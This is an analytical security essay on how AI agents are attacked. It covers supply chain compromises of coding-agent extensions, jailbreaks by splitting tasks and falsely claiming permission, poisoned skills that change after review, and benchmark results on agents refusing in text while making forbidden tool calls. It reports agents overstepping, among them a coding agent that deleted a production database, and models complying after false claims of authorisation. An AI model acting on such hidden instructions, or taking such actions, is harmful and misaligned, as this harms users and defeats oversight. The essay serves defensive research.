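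The use of the agents is difficult to classify. The malware impersonated the user, giving each agent a prompt as though the user had typed it, with the protections switched off. This resembles a jailbreak, except that the agent was working against the user's wishes. It wasn't an indirect prompt injection either, because the agent didn't come across the instructions in a document while doing some other task.

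The attack as a whole was therefore a supply chain attack, with impersonation as its second step. Perfectly separating instructions from data would not have helped, because the malware's prompt arrived where the user's instructions go. A model might still have refused the request because of its content, but the malware was already running with the developer's privileges and could look for credentials without the agent's help.

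### Amazon Q

In July 2025 an attacker altered Amazon Q's extension for Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, by adding a prompt that told the agent to wipe users' systems. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) reports that the extension's build system held a GitHub access token with broader permissions than it should have had. The attacker used the token to add malicious code to the extension's public repository, and Amazon's release process automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

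According to Tenable's *CVE-2025-8217*, the code was meant to run when the editor loaded the extension and call Amazon's separate command-line agent. A syntax error made the call fail, so AWS found no changes to any customer's systems. Amazon revoked the token, withdrew the release and told customers to replace it with version 1.85.0.

All three tests point to a supply chain attack. An outsider controlled an official component, and neither Amazon nor the extension's users wanted what it was designed to do. The attack's failure doesn't change this classification, since only the attacker's mistake protected customers. As with Nx, the attacker planned to use ordinary code to instruct an agent that was already on the machine, but here the attacker had tampered with the AI product itself.

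Two later problems with the same product show how small technical differences can change an attack's classification. AWS's *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025) describes malicious instructions in a file. If the agent opened the file during a chat, the instructions could take effect through search commands that could run without the user's confirmation. Exploiting this would be an indirect prompt injection, because the attacker controls only something the agent reads.

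AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) describes a harder case. If a user opened a malicious project and told the editor to trust it, commands in the project's configuration files could run automatically. The project is better classed as a component, and an attack through it would be a supply chain attack on a single user, because the software executed the files and the user could accept or reject the project first. The files still resemble content, since the user may have wanted only to look at a stranger's code. The weakness that AWS fixed in its own software was an accidental bug.

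### Whether OWASP's labels survive

Sotiropoulos and colleagues use the GitHub demonstration as their example of an agentic supply chain vulnerability and the Amazon Q incident as their example of tool misuse. Neither label is the best one under the three tests, because the GitHub attacker controlled a bug report but no component, and the Amazon attacker put code into an official release.

OWASP's own early draft supports this conclusion. It limits tool misuse to cases where an agent misuses a tool it was explicitly granted. If someone poisoned, impersonated or hijacked the tool before the agent used it, the case is a supply chain vulnerability. Under these definitions, the two labels would swap. The GitHub case would be tool misuse, because the agent misused a sound server, and the Amazon case would be a supply chain vulnerability, because the extension was bad before anyone installed it.

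The GitHub label may come from a factual mistake. The draft says the demonstration used a malicious public tool with hidden instructions in its metadata, and cites Invariant Labs. But Invariant Labs wrote that the attack did not require compromised tools, and contrasted it with earlier attacks that did. An attack through a tool's metadata is possible and would be a supply chain attack, but the researchers didn't demonstrate one.

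The GitHub label is defensible if everything an agent reads counts as part of its supply chain, as it does for Yang and colleagues. But the draft's own list of components covers only tools, prompts, plugins, models and the protocols that connect agents, not bug reports. The tool misuse label for Amazon Q is easier to defend because it describes the damage the attacker had planned. However, the call that would have started the agent failed, so the agent never misused a tool.

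The labels matter if a company uses them to choose its defences. A company that treated the GitHub case as a supply chain problem might check the server's publisher, review its code and pin it to one version. The server would pass every check, but the next planted issue would still work. A company that treated the Amazon Q case as tool misuse might restrict what its agents can do. That could have limited the damage, but the company would have no reason to check the next update before installing it.

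Agents can also cause harm without an attacker. Sotiropoulos describes a coding agent from the software company Replit that invented a maintenance task and deleted a production database. Nobody had jailbroken the agent or tampered with its components, so the incident falls outside both classes.

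## Why agents are more exposed to jailbreaking than chatbots

A user can often jailbreak an agent with the same prompts that work on a chatbot, because the same model may be inside both. To say that agents are more exposed could mean that jailbreaks succeed against them more often, or that a successful one does more harm. The usual argument has four premises:

1. Models learn to refuse in conversation, and these refusals do not fully carry over to tool calls.
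2. A jailbroken agent acts, whereas a jailbroken chatbot only informs.
3. A user can divide a long task into steps that each look harmless.
4. An agent's memory and instruction files can carry a false permission from one session to the next.

Researchers have tested whether refusals carry over in controlled experiments. The evidence on task splitting and false permissions comes mostly from real attacks, so it is more realistic but much harder to calculate a rate from.

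### Refusals in text and in tool calls

Developers have mostly taught models to refuse by rewarding refusals written as text. A tool call is a different kind of output, so a model may not have learned to withhold one for the same reasons. This would be a case of the mismatched generalisation that Wei and colleagues described.

Two studies from 2024 compared agents with chatbots directly. In one, *AgentHarm*, Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues (2024) wrote 110 malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, and gave agents imitation tools to carry them out. They then reworded many of the tasks as requests that a chatbot could answer without tools. GPT-4o refused 50.0% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of the chat versions. When the researchers added a standard jailbreak template, it refused 9.1% of the agent tasks and 31.8% of the chat versions. With the template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused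 29.5% of the agent tasks and 72.7% of the chat versions.

The models refused chat requests more often than agent tasks in seven of the eight comparisons. The exception was Claude 3 Haiku when the researchers used the template. Some of the smaller differences may be noise. Every percentage is a multiple of 1/44, so the sample probably contained only 44 prompts, and a gap of seven points would be three prompts.

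*Refusal-Trained LLMs Are Easily Jailbroken As Browser Agents* (Kumar, Lau and colleagues, 2024) found a larger gap when models had a web browser. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) reports that attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 12% of the time in chat, but the browser agent complied with 74% of direct requests and with all of them under a combination of attacks. A later version of the study, *Aligned LLMs Are Not Aligned Browser Agents*, reports that when people rewrote the prompts, the GPT-4o agent pursued 98 of 100 harmful behaviours and an agent based on o1-preview, a reasoning model, pursued 63.

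#### Refusing and acting at the same time

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested six newer models in February 2026. Each model acted as an assistant in a regulated field, such as pharmaceuticals or finance, with mock tools that returned invented personal data. Each field had seven scenarios in which a user tried to obtain forbidden data, using a known jailbreak technique in five and simply asking in two. The researchers also compared system prompts with nothing added at the end, a reminder to check that each call was authorised, or encouragement to use tools proactively.

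The benchmark produced 17,420 usable results, some of them from legitimate requests included as controls. The table shows how often each model avoided attempting any forbidden calls in the jailbreak scenarios.

| Model | Nothing added | Safety reminder | Encouraged to use tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
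| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |

The deployer's wording made a large difference, up to 57 percentage points for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek improved when the prompt encouraged it to use tools, apparently because it then used them less. The researchers could not explain why the encouragement reduced its tool use.

The benchmark is named for cases where a model attempted a forbidden tool call but refused in its final message. When encouraged to use tools, GPT-5.2 refused in text in 266 runs and attempted a forbidden call in 211 of them (79%). Claude did so in 7% of its text refusals. Even with the safety reminder, the six models produced 219 such cases, about 5% of the runs.

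GPT-5.2 sometimes blacked out personal data in its message while putting the real values in a tool call. In one run, Claude wrote in its reasoning that it had identified a jailbreak attempt and would not help bypass security. It then tried to read four production credentials, arguing that the access controls would decide whether the user had permission. An enforcement layer blocked the calls, but they would have succeeded in the runs without one.

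These results show that a written refusal is poor evidence that an agent did nothing. Cartagena and Teixeira didn't test the same requests without tools, so their results don't show that agents are easier to jailbreak than chatbots. They also scored the text only after the last tool call, so some models may have looked up the data and then decided not to reveal it. That would be a partial refusal, although a real database would already have received the query.

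Cartagena and Teixeira attribute most of Claude's lead to its avoidance of tools. With nothing added to the prompt, Claude made no tool call in 74% of runs. When they counted only runs with at least one call, every model's safe rate fell to between 11% and 24%. But this comparison is unfair to Claude because it leaves out many successful refusals. In most of the fields, any call to a data-access tool counted as forbidden, so not calling a tool was often the correct way to refuse.

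#### How much carries over

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Before Retrieval Begins*, found the same mismatch in seven small open models that could fetch a web page. When a model fetched a page for a harmful request, it wrote a refusal in the same turn 33.6% of the time. But the models fetched the page for 95–100% of harmless requests and 8–90% of harmful ones, depending on the model, so their training had affected their tool use, though very unevenly.

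The researchers then trained each model, without tools, on 80 harmful requests paired with plain-text refusals and 80 harmless exchanges. In three models, harmful tool calls fell by 20 to 62 percentage points, and the models still made at least 95% of the harmless calls. In the other four, the training damaged ordinary tool use, so the result is hard to interpret. The researchers also trained each model only once. The results suggest that refusals can carry over from text to tool calls, but that developers can't assume they will.

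A model that doesn't call a tool can still give a harmful answer. Mistral-7B rarely fetched the page for a harmful request, but it often gave a harmful answer from memory instead. In total, 67% of its responses to harmful requests were harmful, yet an evaluator who counted only tool calls would have rated it the safest of the seven models.

### Acting instead of informing

If a chatbot explains how to run a phishing campaign, someone still has to run it. An agent with the right tools can find the targets, write the messages and send them. A filter may catch harmful text before anyone uses it, but a payment or a deleted file can be hard to reverse.

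A jailbreak is more dangerous if the agent remains competent afterward. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested this by comparing each malicious task with a harmless version on the same subject. After the jailbreak template, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the malicious tasks it didn't refuse, compared with 82.0% on the harmless ones. The jailbreak therefore left the model's basic skills intact, but the tasks were fairly easy and the tools were imitations, so the result doesn't show that the model could have carried out a serious crime.

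How much the difference between acting and informing matters also depends on the harm. Someone who wants a recipe for a poison needs information, which a chatbot can supply as well as an agent can.

Agents are also harder to jailbreak than chatbots in one way. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that jailbroken models often start to comply and then refuse. By then, a chatbot may have given away the important information, while an agent may not have finished its task. How much this helps the defender depends on when the agent refuses, and attackers' own records include a case where the refusal came too late.

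### The Talos logs

In August 2026 Cisco Talos, the network equipment company's threat intelligence group, published an analysis of records left by people using AI for hacking and fraud. Coding tools such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini can leave prompt logs on the user's machine. According to Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics*, the attackers had accidentally exposed these files online. Some cases included long transcripts, while others had only the agent's instruction files, its configuration and the tools it had produced.

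Talos sorted the users into three groups:

- Some used AI as a malicious software engineer, to write attack tools.
- Some used it to expand criminal operations, such as cryptocurrency fraud.
- Some used it to look for vulnerabilities, either for bug bounties (rewards that companies pay for reported flaws) or under that pretext.

#### Claims of permission

Talos found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Most of the time, users only had to claim they had permission, by saying that they owned the target, were in a hacking competition or were working on a bug bounty. The models usually accepted this without checking.

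One user was building a system to send bulk email to tens of millions of addresses. The model objected that the recipients had never signed up with the company named in the messages, and called the plan "phishing-adjacent". The user falsely replied that about 50 million people had once belonged to the service. In response, the model withdrew its objection and invented an innocent explanation for the datasets it could see were named after other companies.

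Another user asked for a tool to test a home network's defences against denial-of-service attacks, which flood a target with traffic. The model asked some questions about the target, then built the tool. The user then complained that bots weren't connecting properly and asked the model to remove the authentication. The user also mentioned Android televisions, and already seemed to control nearly 2,000 of them. From then on the model objected, but it had already delivered the basic tool. Its refusals still had some effect, because the user couldn't fix the tool's faults without the model's help.

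A model can't easily solve this problem by refusing more requests. A security tester with permission may make exactly the same request as an attacker, and the model usually can't check who is telling the truth.

#### The operator's skill

Talos concluded that what people achieved with AI depended largely on the skill they already had. Unskilled users could produce working tools but struggled to repair or improve them. A user who apparently worked as a junior security tester had an agent try around 1.9 million passwords against a website, and none worked. By contrast, a French-speaking operator who was better at running intrusions than at writing software used an agent to help turn public research on a known flaw into a system for stealing credentials. Its target list had 9,180 hosts, and Talos found data collected from 54 targets.

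A jailbroken agent can replace some of an attacker's labour and programming skill, but less of their judgement. It can take hundreds of actions for someone who doesn't know which ones are worthwhile. Agents probably add the most danger over chatbots when users know what they want to attack but lack the time or programming skill to do it.

#### Limits of the sample

These logs come from attackers who made security mistakes, so they leave out more careful attackers, who may use different methods. People who gave up after an early refusal would also have left fewer records, which would make guardrails look weaker than they are.

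Talos reports no total number of requests or refusals, so its finding that "most" users could persuade the models isn't a success rate. It also couldn't always tell whether a user had real permission, so some of the compliance it recorded may have been correct, particularly in the bug bounty group.

Talos's cases don't fully support its broad conclusion that guardrails accomplished little. Some models asked for written authorisation or a link to a bug bounty programme before testing a company's systems, and one refused to run an exploit against a live website. The logs are good evidence that simple claims of permission can work on agents in real use, but they can't show how often this happens, or whether the same claims would have worked less well on a chatbot.

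### Dividing a task into harmless steps

A guardrail that judges each request separately can miss a plan that is harmful only as a whole. But splitting a task also gives the guardrail more chances to catch the attacker. Suppose it would block the whole request with probability F, or each of n smaller requests with probability f, independently. Splitting helps the attacker if

(1 − f)^n > 1 − F

If a whole request has a 95% chance of being blocked (F = 0.95), splitting it into 20 steps (n = 20) helps the attacker only if each step's chance of being blocked (f) is below about 14%. The whole request gets through 5% of the time. All 20 steps get through about 82% of the time if f is 0.01, but only about 1% of the time if f is 0.2. Splitting therefore depends on steps that look ordinary, which are easy to find in programming and security work because attackers and defenders do many of the same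 things.

A chatbot user can split a harmful request into parts that look harmless, but then has to put the answers together and act on them. With agents, software can do this. Talos describes a toolkit called Hephaestus that divided intrusions among more than a dozen agents with narrow roles, guided by 15 playbooks. No agent had the full objective, and the instructions used neutral verbs in place of openly hostile ones. The operators broke into a series of targets, mainly in Southeast Asia, and Talos found little or no sign that the models had resisted.

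#### The 2025 espionage campaign

Anthropic reported a similar case in November 2025. A group that the company believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. The group succeeded in a few cases. The operators told Claude it was working for a legitimate security firm on defensive tests, and split the attack into small technical tasks that they gave it without the full context.

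Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a few important decisions. Claude also overstated some findings and invented some credentials, so the operators still had to check its results. The campaign is good evidence that splitting up a task and falsely claiming permission can together jailbreak a closely monitored hosted model. The 80–90% estimate is less certain because Anthropic published few technical details that outsiders could check.

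#### Do agents notice the whole?

*SEAM* (Zhou, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents recognise harm that no single step reveals. In one of its 600 tasks, a user asks an agent to book a spa session for a client. One screen shows that the hot tub is 40 °C, and another notes that the client is pregnant and should avoid water above 38 °C.

General-purpose models such as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Kimi-K3 went ahead with the harmful action in 17.5–91.6% of runs, depending on the model and its settings. When the user's instruction included one sentence stating the danger, the range fell to 1.1–22.0%. The agents had nearly always opened the relevant pages, and some described the conflict in their reasoning before confirming the booking. These runs don't measure jailbreaking, because nobody was trying to jailbreak the agents. But an agent that fails to act on a danger it could work out from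 two accurate screens is unlikely to be reliable when a user deliberately hides the danger.

Testing an agent on a single decision can miss much of the risk. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares six models in simulated harmful tasks. At a fixed point where the next tool call would be unsafe, the models complied in 0–7.3% of cases. When an automated auditor interacted with the agent as the task developed, they complied in 14.5–47.0%. Kimi K2.6's compliance rate, for example, rose from 0.0% to 23.3%. The interactive test may also have put more pressure on the models, so task length may not explain the whole difference. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), which tested thirteen models on long tasks with tools, also found that unsafe failures built up over successive turns.

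### False permissions that last

A user who lies to a chatbot about having permission may have to repeat the lie in each new conversation. Many agents load saved memories or instruction files at the start of every session, so the user has to write the lie there only once. Some chatbots have memories too, but an agent can also act on the false permission while the user is away.

Talos found several examples. In a saved memory, a fraudster who probably spoke Russian described all targets as "pre-approved" and told the model not to refuse on ethical grounds. A Spanish-speaking attacker used several configuration files in OpenClaw, a framework for running agents, to give an agent the lasting identity of a criminal hacker. Both cases are still jailbreaking, as is installing a skill to loosen an agent's restrictions.

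The French-speaking operator had also approved 121 command patterns in advance, so the harness let the agent run them without stopping for approval. This differs from a false memory, which works by persuading the model.

A lasting permission doesn't always work. The model behind the Spanish-speaking attacker's agent refused to look for vulnerabilities in a Telegram app, despite the identity it had been given. The Talos cases show that attackers use this method and sometimes succeed, but nobody has measured how much better it works than making the same claim again each time.

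In *Jailbreak Context Lingers*, Wang, Jian and colleagues (2026) tested whether a safety reminder stops an agent partway through a task when an earlier jailbreak prompt is still in its context. They paused eight open models shortly before a possible unauthorised action, such as a transfer of funds, then resumed each model twice from the same point, once with a neutral reminder and once with a reminder to check safety and permissions. Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action both times in 85.7% of pairs, compared with 1.0% for Qwen3.6-27B. The safety reminder also made some models fail at legitimate tasks, with the highest rate, 13.1%, for Mistral-Small-24B.

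These figures are weaker evidence of lingering jailbreaks than the paper's title suggests, because they combine pairs that kept the jailbreak prompt with a similar number in which the researchers had replaced it with harmless text. Qwen3-14B took the unauthorised action both times in 651 pairs, but at most 384 of the pairs contained a jailbreak, so it must have done so in at least 267 pairs without one. The experiment shows that a late reminder is an unreliable safeguard for some models, but these totals can't show how much of the problem the jailbreak caused. The experiment also didn't test whether a false permission survives into a new session, because it stayed within single tasks.

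### Objections

#### Agents leave more evidence

A jailbroken agent may make hundreds of tool calls, whereas a chatbot jailbreak may consist of one prompt and one answer. A monitor therefore has more to examine when the target is an agent, and should be more likely to catch the attacker. Anthropic detected the espionage campaign, and Talos could study the attackers it investigated only because their tools had kept records.

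This helps defenders, but only if someone sees the evidence in time. Anthropic detected the campaign after the group had already broken into some of its targets. Talos found its records on the attackers' side, where victims couldn't normally see them. Splitting a task across sessions also leaves less evidence in each one. Axios reports that some attackers appeared to be using stolen company accounts. Closing such an account might do the attackers little harm and would also inconvenience its owner. Nick Biasini of Talos advised companies to log what agents do on their networks and not to trust model guardrails.

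#### Newer models refuse better

The models tested in *AgentHarm* and *Mind the GAP* are now old, and their scores shouldn't be applied to the best current models. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Claude Opus 5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-sol carried out the harmful action in at most 3.6% of runs, far less often than the other models. This was partly because they were cautious or failed to finish tasks. In three of the five configurations tested, they completed only 24.2–65.5% of the harmless versions. But GPT-6.1-sol at its low-effort setting completed 83.6% of the harmless versions and carried out the harmful action in 3.6% of runs, so an agent can be both fairly safe and useful.

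But a model that does well on one test may not do well on another. In *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused every task in one experiment and none in another, which tested whether models noticed they were in a production environment. Better refusals also protect chatbots, so they make agents safer without necessarily closing the gap in exposure between the two. To measure that gap for current models, researchers would have to give the same model the same harmful requests with and without tools, as the 2024 studies tried to do.

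#### Attackers can switch to an uncensored model

A model's refusal may only delay a determined attacker. When one Spanish-speaking attacker's first model refused, the attacker switched to one without such restrictions. The new agent found real flaws in Telegram apps, and in at least one case it copied a database with over 1,300 users and prepared a withdrawal of funds.

The delay can still be useful. Axios reports that the hackers mostly used closed models even though uncensored ones were available, which suggests they found the closed models more capable or more convenient. Refusals can deny attackers those advantages, but once an attack runs on an uncensored model, only the target's own defences can stop it.

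## Why agents are more exposed to supply chain attacks than ordinary software

The claim that agents are more exposed to supply chain attacks than ordinary software rests on when they load components, what those components are made of, who chooses them and what they can access. The evidence is good on timing and on components written in plain text, but thinner on how agents choose components. Inherited privileges are a smaller difference than people often assume, because a malicious package in ordinary software also runs with its user's privileges.

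### One skill from publication to harm

Suppose an attacker tries to use a skill for preparing software releases to steal the credential that the company's coding agent pushes code with.

1. In March the attacker publishes the skill. It consists only of instructions, one of which sends the agent to a setup guide on an outside website. The guide is harmless for now. A scanner that looks for malicious code finds none, because the skill is plain text.
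2. In April a programmer asks the agent to organise the company's releases. The agent searches a marketplace and picks the skill for its description and its many installs. The programmer approves it without reading it.
3. In June the attacker rewrites the setup guide. The company's copy of the skill stays the same, so comparing file versions reveals nothing.
4. A week later the programmer asks for a release. The agent loads the skill, fetches the new guide and runs the command it finds there.
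5. The command runs with the programmer's privileges, finds the credential and sends it to the attacker.

A malicious package could carry out the theft just as easily. The skill's advantage to an attacker is that it could pass a review in March and become harmful in June without any change to what the company had installed.

### Loading after the review

Yang and colleagues argue that an agent picks many of its dependencies while it runs. A review can therefore be accurate when it is done but wrong by the time the agent acts.

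#### The AIR demonstration

In June 2026 the security firm AIR demonstrated this with a skill called brand-landingpage, which offered to build a web page using Google's design tool Stitch. According to The Hacker News (2026), AIR made the skill look trustworthy by getting it into a marketplace repository with about 36,000 stars, which GitHub users award to projects they like. The maintainers accepted it after a few days, so it appeared with the repository's star count. AIR then ran an Instagram advertisement aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers.

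The skill directed agents to install Stitch's software by following documentation at a web address that AIR controlled. At first the address led to Google's real documentation. Scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA, and those built into the marketplace skills.sh, examined only the submitted files and cleared them. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page with one containing instructions to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, which counted about 26,000 agents from these messages.

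Other people could check the method but not the number of agents. Hoppe (2026), in *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, followed the traces on GitHub and found the file still online in September. It contained no malicious lines. It told agents to trust the documentation over what they already knew, install whatever was missing and spare the user the technical details. Hoppe points out that this is reasonable advice for a new tool and that only the address was wrong. The figure of 26,000 agents and the claim that some belonged to corporate accounts come only from AIR, which was launching its own managed skill marketplace at the time, according to The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (2026).

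This is better classed as a supply chain attack through a component that was malicious from the start, because AIR wrote both the skill and the changed page it sent agents to. An attack through an outside document like this page would usually be an indirect prompt injection.

It is unclear how many skills could change in this way. According to SiliconANGLE, AIR found more than 17,800 public add-ons that drew instructions from unverified outside sources. The security company ESET found that under 1% of the skills it analysed actively sought new instructions from unverified sources. Both findings could be right, because AIR gave a count rather than a share, and "drew instructions" may be a looser test than "actively sought" them.

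#### The cloned Paperclip skills

A real attacker used similar timing a few weeks later. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes an account that copied Paperclip, a popular AI tool, on July 2, 2026, and published it under a nearly identical name. By July 5 the copied skills were on skills.sh, which the software company Vercel runs. They were still clean when they began to collect installs. On July 11 the attacker added a malicious setup guide. An agent that followed it would download and run a program that searched the machine for credentials.

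The skills' main files still described legitimate tasks. Agents opened the setup guide only when they needed to install or start Paperclip, and some skills linked to it only through another skill. Because skills load in stages, a reviewer who reads only the main file may find nothing wrong. Vercel and GitHub removed the skills on August 2, within 12 hours of hearing from Zenity. By then the malicious version had been available for 22 days.

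#### The tool update gap

Components made of code can also change after a review. *Beyond Prompt Injection* (Kan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) calls this the tool update gap. An agent framework may check a tool when someone installs it, but later versions keep the old permissions without another check.

In November 2026, researchers tested seven frameworks, including Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. They installed a harmless tool, such as one that tidies up text, and later replaced it with a version that did the same job but also took an action the user hadn't requested. Depending on the test, this action sent out a fake credential, placed an order through a test service or overwrote a file. On average, it succeeded in 97.6% of tasks, while the agents completed 95.9% of the legitimate work. The tool's name and description stayed the same, and the extra action happened inside the tool,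 so the model had nothing suspicious to refuse.

The high success rate is partly built into the design, because a tool's code runs whenever the agent calls it, so a comparison within the main experiment is more informative. The researchers added a code review before installation, which the frameworks don't include by default. The review stopped the malicious version in all 105 rounds when they submitted it at the start, but the attack succeeded in 100.0% of tasks when they submitted the harmless version first and updated it afterwards.

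This shows that a single check gives little protection against later changes. Kan and colleagues wrote the tools and made the switch themselves, so their result doesn't measure how often attackers could take over a real tool's updates.

Ordinary software has the same problem to some extent. Kan and colleagues cite XZ Utils, a Linux compression library whose maintainer spent about two years earning trust before adding a backdoor. But a company can delay a library update until someone has reviewed it, which it can't do with a linked web page unless it keeps its own copy.

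### Text that works as a program

An agent may act directly on a skill's text, whereas text in ordinary software, such as a manual, has no effect until a person acts on it. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) studied 67,453 skills on ClawHub, the public marketplace for the agent framework OpenClaw, as of May 31, 2026. Only about 10% included code files, so a scanner that examines only code would have had nothing to check in the rest.

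Text is also harder to judge than code. Antivirus software can recognise a known malicious program by its signature, but an instruction to upload a log file may be normal in one skill and theft in another, depending on where the file goes and whether the user expects it to go there.

Koc and colleagues compared three kinds of scanner on ClawHub. VirusTotal, a Google-owned service, combines the results of about 70 antivirus and reputation tools. NVIDIA's SkillSpector checks a skill's instructions and the abilities it requests. The third searches for risky patterns in code and text. Only 0.69% of the skills were flagged by all three scanners, and 81.9% of the skills with any flag were flagged by just one.

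VirusTotal flagged 150 of the 206 skills that ClawHub's automated review classified as malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 14. Of the 25,504 skills that the review labeled suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3%. Some disagreement is expected because the scanners checked for partly different things. The figures can't establish which scanner was right, because the language model that produced the final verdicts was given the scanners' results, and no person checked those verdicts for the published dataset.

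#### Poisoned documentation

In April 2026, Qu, Deng and colleagues (*Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems*) tested whether agents would act on malicious text. They generated 1,070 malicious skills from 81 starting examples and hid the harmful part in the documentation instead of giving the agent a direct order. They tested these skills on eight combinations of four frameworks (Claude Code, OpenHands, Codex and Gemini CLI) and five models.

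The attack got past the defences in 11.6% to 33.5% of cases, depending on the combination. Direct malicious instructions never worked in the best-defended set-up. This suggests that training models to reject suspicious orders helps, but protects less well against harmful material that looks like ordinary reference text.

A company can't judge its risk from the model alone, because the framework also matters. Removing the framework's protections multiplied one model's rate of harmful execution by 11.3 but barely changed another's. Qu and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the frameworks' makers, who confirmed four security problems and fixed two.

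The tests began after the agent had loaded the malicious skill, so these rates don't measure how likely a published skill is to harm someone. That likelihood also depends on whether anyone finds the skill, installs it and uses it for a relevant task.

#### Lasting and hidden instructions

A malicious skill may also change what an agent does the next time it starts, as VirusTotal's *From Automation to Infection (Part II)* (2026) describes. Removing the skill may not undo this if its instructions are already in the agent's memory or settings. Google Cloud, which sells a scanning service based on VirusTotal's technology, argues that defenders need a wider definition of a malicious file, because instruction files and settings can influence what an agent trusts and runs.

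Human reviewers can miss malicious text too, because the text on their screen may differ from what the model receives. VirusTotal analysed a sample of 35,878 submitted skills in October 2026, and its related post, *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026), discusses this problem.

### Choosing components without a person

An agent can choose which package to install during a task, whereas a person usually makes that choice for ordinary software. Developers don't review everything, and a package they choose may bring in dozens of others they have never heard of. But Yang and colleagues note that agents treat installing a package as a routine step rather than a security decision.

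#### Invented package names

Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist. Trying to install one normally fails harmlessly, but an attacker can register the invented name with a public registry so that the installation succeeds and delivers malware. Yang and colleagues call this "hallucination squatting" and cite evidence that the same invented names recur across models and prompts. An attacker can therefore predict which names are worth registering.

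Even a rare mistake could be useful to an attacker. Suppose, for illustration, that agents carry out a million installations a day and use one particular invented package name once in every 10,000. An attacker who registered that name would receive 100 installations a day without advertising.

Chatbots also invent package names, but their users have to copy the name and run the install command. Some will look up the package first and notice that it is new or has no known author. An agent can invent a name and install the package without a person checking it.

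Documentation can give attackers a similar opening. Websites provide llms.txt files to guide language models. TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* reported in August 2026 that researchers had examined these files and found unclaimed references, which criminals could exploit, on 120 domains. In such a case the model may have read the documentation correctly, and the mistake is in the documentation.

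#### What a user's approval covers

Asking the user for permission helps only if the user can see what they are approving. In the experiment by Kan and colleagues, some frameworks asked for approval before a tool call, but the approval covered only the call, not the code behind it. A user could therefore approve the same familiar call before and after the malicious update.

None of this shows how often agents install components that nobody asked for. In AIR's demonstration, people installed the skill themselves after seeing an advertisement, and the agent then followed the skill's setup instructions. To measure the difference from ordinary software, researchers would need to give developers and agents the same tasks and compare which components they install.

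### Inherited privileges

A malicious skill can do much less on an agent that runs in a sandbox without credentials than on one that runs on a programmer's laptop. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, argues that installing a malicious skill gives it complete control of the agent's identity, because nothing isolates the skill from the agent's authority, but that is too strong as a general rule.

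An ordinary malicious package on that laptop could read the same files as the skill. The program in the cloned Paperclip skills looked in 127 places on a Mac or Linux machine, including those where developers keep cloud credentials and AI coding tool settings, and didn't need an agent to read any of them.

Agents add to the danger because people connect them to email, code repositories and business systems so that they can complete whole tasks, which gives a single agent a lot of access. A malicious skill can use that access without containing any code, by instructing the agent to call tools it already has. For example, a program written to steal files might not be able to search a company's bug tracker, but an agent connected to the tracker can.

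### Counts of malicious skills

Attackers began publishing malicious skills on ClawHub within weeks of OpenClaw's rise. OpenSourceMalware, which tracks them, counted 28 published between January 27 and 29, 2026, and another 386 between January 31 and February 2. The skills posed as automated cryptocurrency trading tools and delivered programs that steal passwords and keys. They all communicated with the same server, so one group may have been responsible for most of the first wave.

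Several security companies then counted malicious skills. Koi (2026) searched ClawHub and updated its total as the marketplace grew. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026), in *Technical Report*, counted confirmed malicious payloads for Snyk. VirusTotal (2026) had analysed over 3,016 OpenClaw skills by early February and reported hundreds with malicious characteristics. Unit 42 reports that Bitdefender found about 17% of the skills it examined in the platform's first few weeks to be malicious.

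*Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) provides a useful check on these figures, since most of the researchers work at universities. They collected skills from two community registries in January 2026 and used automated analysis to pick out 4,287 suspicious ones. They ran each skill in an isolated environment with fake credentials to see whether it would steal them. Two researchers then reviewed the skills that had behaved suspiciously.

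| Who counted | Skills examined | Malicious | Share | Employer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi, first count, February 2026 | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 | 11.9% | Security company |
| Koi, February 16, 2026 | Over 10,700 on ClawHub | 824 | About 7.7% | Security company |
| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, February 2026 | 3,984 from major marketplaces | 76 | 1.9% | Security company |
| Liu and colleagues, January 2026 | 98,380 from two registries | 157 | 0.16% | Mostly universities |
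| Koc and colleagues, May 2026 | 67,453 on ClawHub | 206 | 0.31% | Mostly OpenClaw and NVIDIA |

The shares of malicious skills range from about one in 600 to one in eight. At Koi's first rate, someone who installed ten random skills would have had about a 72% chance of getting at least one malicious skill, compared with about 3% at the rate in May.

Some of this variation is probably real. Koi began counting just after the first wave of attacks, when ClawHub was small, so a few hundred malicious skills made up a large share of it. Liu and colleagues studied different registries and attributed 54.1% of the malicious skills to a single actor. One prolific attacker can therefore change the share substantially, so one month's average does not reliably predict the next month's.

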